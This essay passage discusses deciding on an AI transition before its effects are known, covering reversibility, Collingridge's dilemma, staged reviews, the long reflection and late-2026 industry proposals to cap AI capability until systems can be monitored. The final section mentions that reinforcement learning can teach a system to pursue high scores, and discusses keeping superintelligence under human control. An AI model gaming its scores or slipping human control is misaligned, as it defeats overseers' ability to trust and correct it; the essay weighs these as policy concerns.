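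## Acting before the evidence is complete: reversibility, stages and delay

Governments and companies are already making decisions about an AI transition, and will have to make many more before anyone knows how it will affect people. There are several proposals for how to decide well without that knowledge. Most involve gathering information before making commitments, and how much that helps depends on what people can still do once they have it.

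### What finding out is worth

Suppose a transition is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and staying as we are is worth 0. If nobody can undo the transition, its expected value is:

½ × 100 + ½ × (−100) = 0

People would learn afterwards which result they had got, but the expected value would still be 0 because they couldn't act on what they learned. Now suppose they can undo a bad transition at a total cost of 10, which includes the harm they suffer in the meantime:

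½ × 100 + ½ × (−10) = 45

If people could learn beforehand whether the transition would be good, they would go ahead only if it was, and the expected value would be 50. So a later judgement is worth almost as much as an advance judgement if people can reverse the transition with little loss, and nothing if they can't reverse it at all.

"Wait and see" can therefore be good or bad advice. If it means letting the transition happen and judging it later, it is good only while people can still go back. If it means holding off until more is known, it keeps the choice open but helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Delay also harms people who need the benefits sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

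The figure of 45 assumes that people would recognise a bad result. Suppose instead that they approve of a good outcome with a probability of 0.95, and that they undo whatever they disapprove of, at a cost of 10. The expected value then depends heavily on how often they would approve of a bad outcome:

| Probability of approving a bad outcome | Expected value if people can undo it | Expected value if they can't |
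|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 33.25 | 0 |

Being able to go back is worth very little to people who have adapted so well that they would never want to.

Some parts of a transition would also be much easier to undo than others. A school can drop an AI tutor next term, but a hospital that has stopped teaching doctors to search for polyps can start again only while someone still knows how to do it. Early farmers could not return to foraging once there were too many of them to feed that way.

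### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, thought this problem affected technology in general. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily control a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that by the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". By then, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and many will defend it. If the cost of undoing a bad transition rose from 10 to 60 while people were finding out that it was bad, the expected value in the first example would fall from 45 to 20.

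*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds the dilemma too pessimistic when compared with several decades of experience. Taken literally, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology well, but people have managed many new technologies well because the risks were already familiar. Chemists, for example, already know what the pollutants in a new engine's exhaust do. Civil aviation is safe instead because its risks are concentrated in a fairly small number of standardised systems run by competent organisations, which can build in several layers of protection.

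The same article identifies harder cases, including risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and technologies that are diffuse and hard to define. AI's effects on human nature fit both descriptions. Britain could license IVF because it took place in clinics, but people talk to AI companions at home, and the effects depend on what they would otherwise have done with that time.

Collingridge also thought control was possible. Genus and Stirling point out that people who cite his dilemma often neglect his remedies. He advised societies to keep several technical options available, prefer technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes, and favour many small units over a few very large ones. For AI, this might mean having many independent suppliers of assistants and having some doctors continue to work without AI.

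These precautions cost money every year. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, AI support saved work and found more cancers. A hospital that kept some radiologists working unaided would give up part of that benefit to preserve a skill it might never need. It is reasonable for a few hospitals to do this, but each would prefer to leave it to another.

### Small steps and regular reviews

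Popper denied that anyone could predict the course of history, but he thought people could still improve their societies. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he recommended "piecemeal social engineering", or reforming one institution at a time, comparing the results with what the reformers expected, and correcting the mistakes. Redesigning a whole society changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper also advised reformers to fight the worst evils instead of aiming at an ideal, because people agree more easily about what is intolerable than about what is best.

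Von Neumann reached a similar view in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, quoted at length in Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, and put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". But he also warned that technology was starting to affect the whole earth, so people could no longer absorb rapid change by spreading it over a wider area. Global effects also make piecemeal reform harder, because reformers need an unreformed place for comparison.

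Blackford recommends a similar approach to enhancement. He thinks moderate enhancement must come before radical enhancement, with "successive stocktakes, decision points, and iterations". Each stage would supply some of the role models that the first radically enhanced people would otherwise lack. He also suggests that people try to limit how awful the worst outcome could be, judged by their present values, and that enhancement should not weaken people's empathy for one another. If enhanced and unenhanced people lost that empathy, they might stop cooperating. Reviewers could look for signs of this well before they knew whether enhanced lives were better.

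The reviewers might also be too cautious. Blackford observes that if earlier generations had foreseen how values would change, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war. His example is a reason not to let each generation veto whatever would shock it, though he does not conclude that people should stop looking ahead.

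Reviewers could also approve too much because their standards drift. Suppose they accept any stage that reduces some valued capacity, such as patience, by no more than 5% from the stage before. After ten stages people could have lost about 40% of it, although every stage passed review. If the reviewers had instead limited the total loss from the original level to 20%, they would have rejected the fifth stage. Recording the original level is easy, but the reviewers at the fifth stage would have to respect a limit set by people whose values they might no longer share.

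Stages help only if people can stop between them. Suppose a first stage would reveal a bad transition six times out of ten and never raise a false alarm. Even if the full transition were irreversible, adding this stage would raise the expected value of attempting the transition from 0 to 30. But if people would continue whatever it revealed, the expected value would return to 0.

Competition could have that effect, as it did when bands that refused to farm lost their land to bands that farmed. Speed could also make reviews useless. Blackford expects radical enhancement to take more than one generation, which would leave plenty of time for reviews. But if AI systems design their own successors, several stages could pass while a committee is still studying the first.

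### The long reflection

Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, has proposed a much longer pause. In *The Precipice* (2020), he suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophes that would permanently destroy its prospects, then take as long as it needs to work out which kind of future would be best, and only then try to bring it about. He calls the second stage the "long reflection". The philosopher William MacAskill supports the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but he doubts it will happen in full and hopes societies can approximate it.

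During a long reflection, people could still cure diseases and build better schools, but they would put off irreversible changes such as remaking human nature. Even centuries of thought would be a short delay if humanity may survive for millions of years, but they would be far too long for someone who is 70 now and hopes that a treatment for ageing will arrive soon.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that somebody would have to stop everyone else from going ahead, perhaps for centuries. He argued that only something like a world government could do this, and that it might never give up its power. MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox. A society may have to lock in some of its institutions to prevent people from locking in their values too early. Rules that protect free speech and free movement would be much safer to lock in than a council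 of philosophers.

MacAskill has since developed a more modest aim at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He calls it "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could steer itself towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. The risk of catastrophe would be low, power would be widely shared, and people with different moral views could develop them and argue about them. People who disagree about posthumans could still agree to aim for this. They would need some shared idea of which futures were good to know that they were on course, but they could sensibly try to keep several futures open before choosing one.

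Reflection would change the values people use to judge its results. Two groups might begin with the same convictions, hear the same arguments in a different order, and end up disagreeing. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse also give reasons to doubt that reflective people would all converge on one view. If the reflection lasted 300 years, none of the people who began it would be there at the end. Their successors would have grown up in a society devoted to caution and debate, and might value both more than they deserve.

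However, a change of values does not always undermine a later judgement. A person who changes her mind because she has heard a better argument has learned something, while Elster's fox has only stopped wanting what he can't have. A long reflection would be worthwhile if most of the changes came from learning. That would be hard to ensure if people did most of their reflecting with AI assistants, which can change their users' views in a single conversation.

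### Imagining how morals might change

The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues Marianne Boenink and Dirk Stemerding developed "techno-moral scenarios" to help people think about changes in values before they happen. The scenarios imagine how a technology and people's morals might alter each other. A real example is the mechanical ventilator, which could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had died. From the late 1960s, doctors and legislators began to adopt a new definition of death.

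To write a scenario, the writers first describe the present moral rules about a practice and how those rules came about. They then introduce the new technology and work out what people would argue about, using patterns that recur in earlier disputes. In one such pattern, critics complain that a practice is unnatural, and others reply that people once said the same about vaccination. Finally, the writers imagine a plausible settlement, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

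Swierstra and his colleagues applied the method to an imagined pill against obesity. A scenario about AI might begin with a translator nobody needs any more. At first her friends pity her. Ten years later, when few people have jobs, they might find it slightly vain of her to want to be needed. Readers who dislike that ending have learned something about their values while they still hold them, and could record it for later reviewers.

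Scenarios are not forecasts, and a skilful writer can make almost any settlement seem natural, so several scenarios with different endings are safer than one. The method works best one or two stages ahead, because the writers have to understand the new morals well enough to describe them. It would not work for Roden's wordless minds, because the writers could not understand their morals that well.

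### Limits on AI in late 2026

In autumn 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies began proposing stages of their own. In September Amodei argued that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI systems better. He warned that AI might help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

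Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, extended the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and said developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control.

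They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Researchers often express the same measurement as "pretraining loss", because they take it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and carry out tasks.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the figures for three OpenAI models:

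| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push companies to rely on reinforcement learning even more, although it can teach a system to pursue high scores. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

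Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that models anyone can download still improved about half as fast as usual when their perplexity stayed the same. If that holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that the two companies' figures can't be directly compared, because Anthropic divides text into smaller pieces.

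Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies could cheat a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to some words that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable. They also worry that researchers would keep discovering better methods during a pause, and that a company could use them all at once when the pause ended. AI's abilities could then quickly rise to nearly the level they would have reached without a pause. They still favour the limit, since the time gained may matter more than the later rush, and some limits might never be lifted.

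The objection about competition also applies to the companies' proposals. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. But a slowdown might shrink the lead less than they fear, because Chinese developers would have less American work to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely.

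Some critics do not want AI companies to set the pace of AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, 2026: *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

This exchange is mainly about safety and control, and concerns human nature only indirectly. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can monitor AI systems. A system could pass that test and still leave the translator with nobody who needs her. The two concerns overlap most for people who think governing themselves is part of a good human life, since Altman and Brockman want to preserve "individual agency" as well as safety. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control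 Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He would let the limits rise as human abilities grow, which would give anyone who wanted more powerful AI a reason to want enhanced people too.

The pauses are also very short for studying how people change. Amodei has suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Engineers can test a model in that time, but the Tennessee tutoring trial took two school years.
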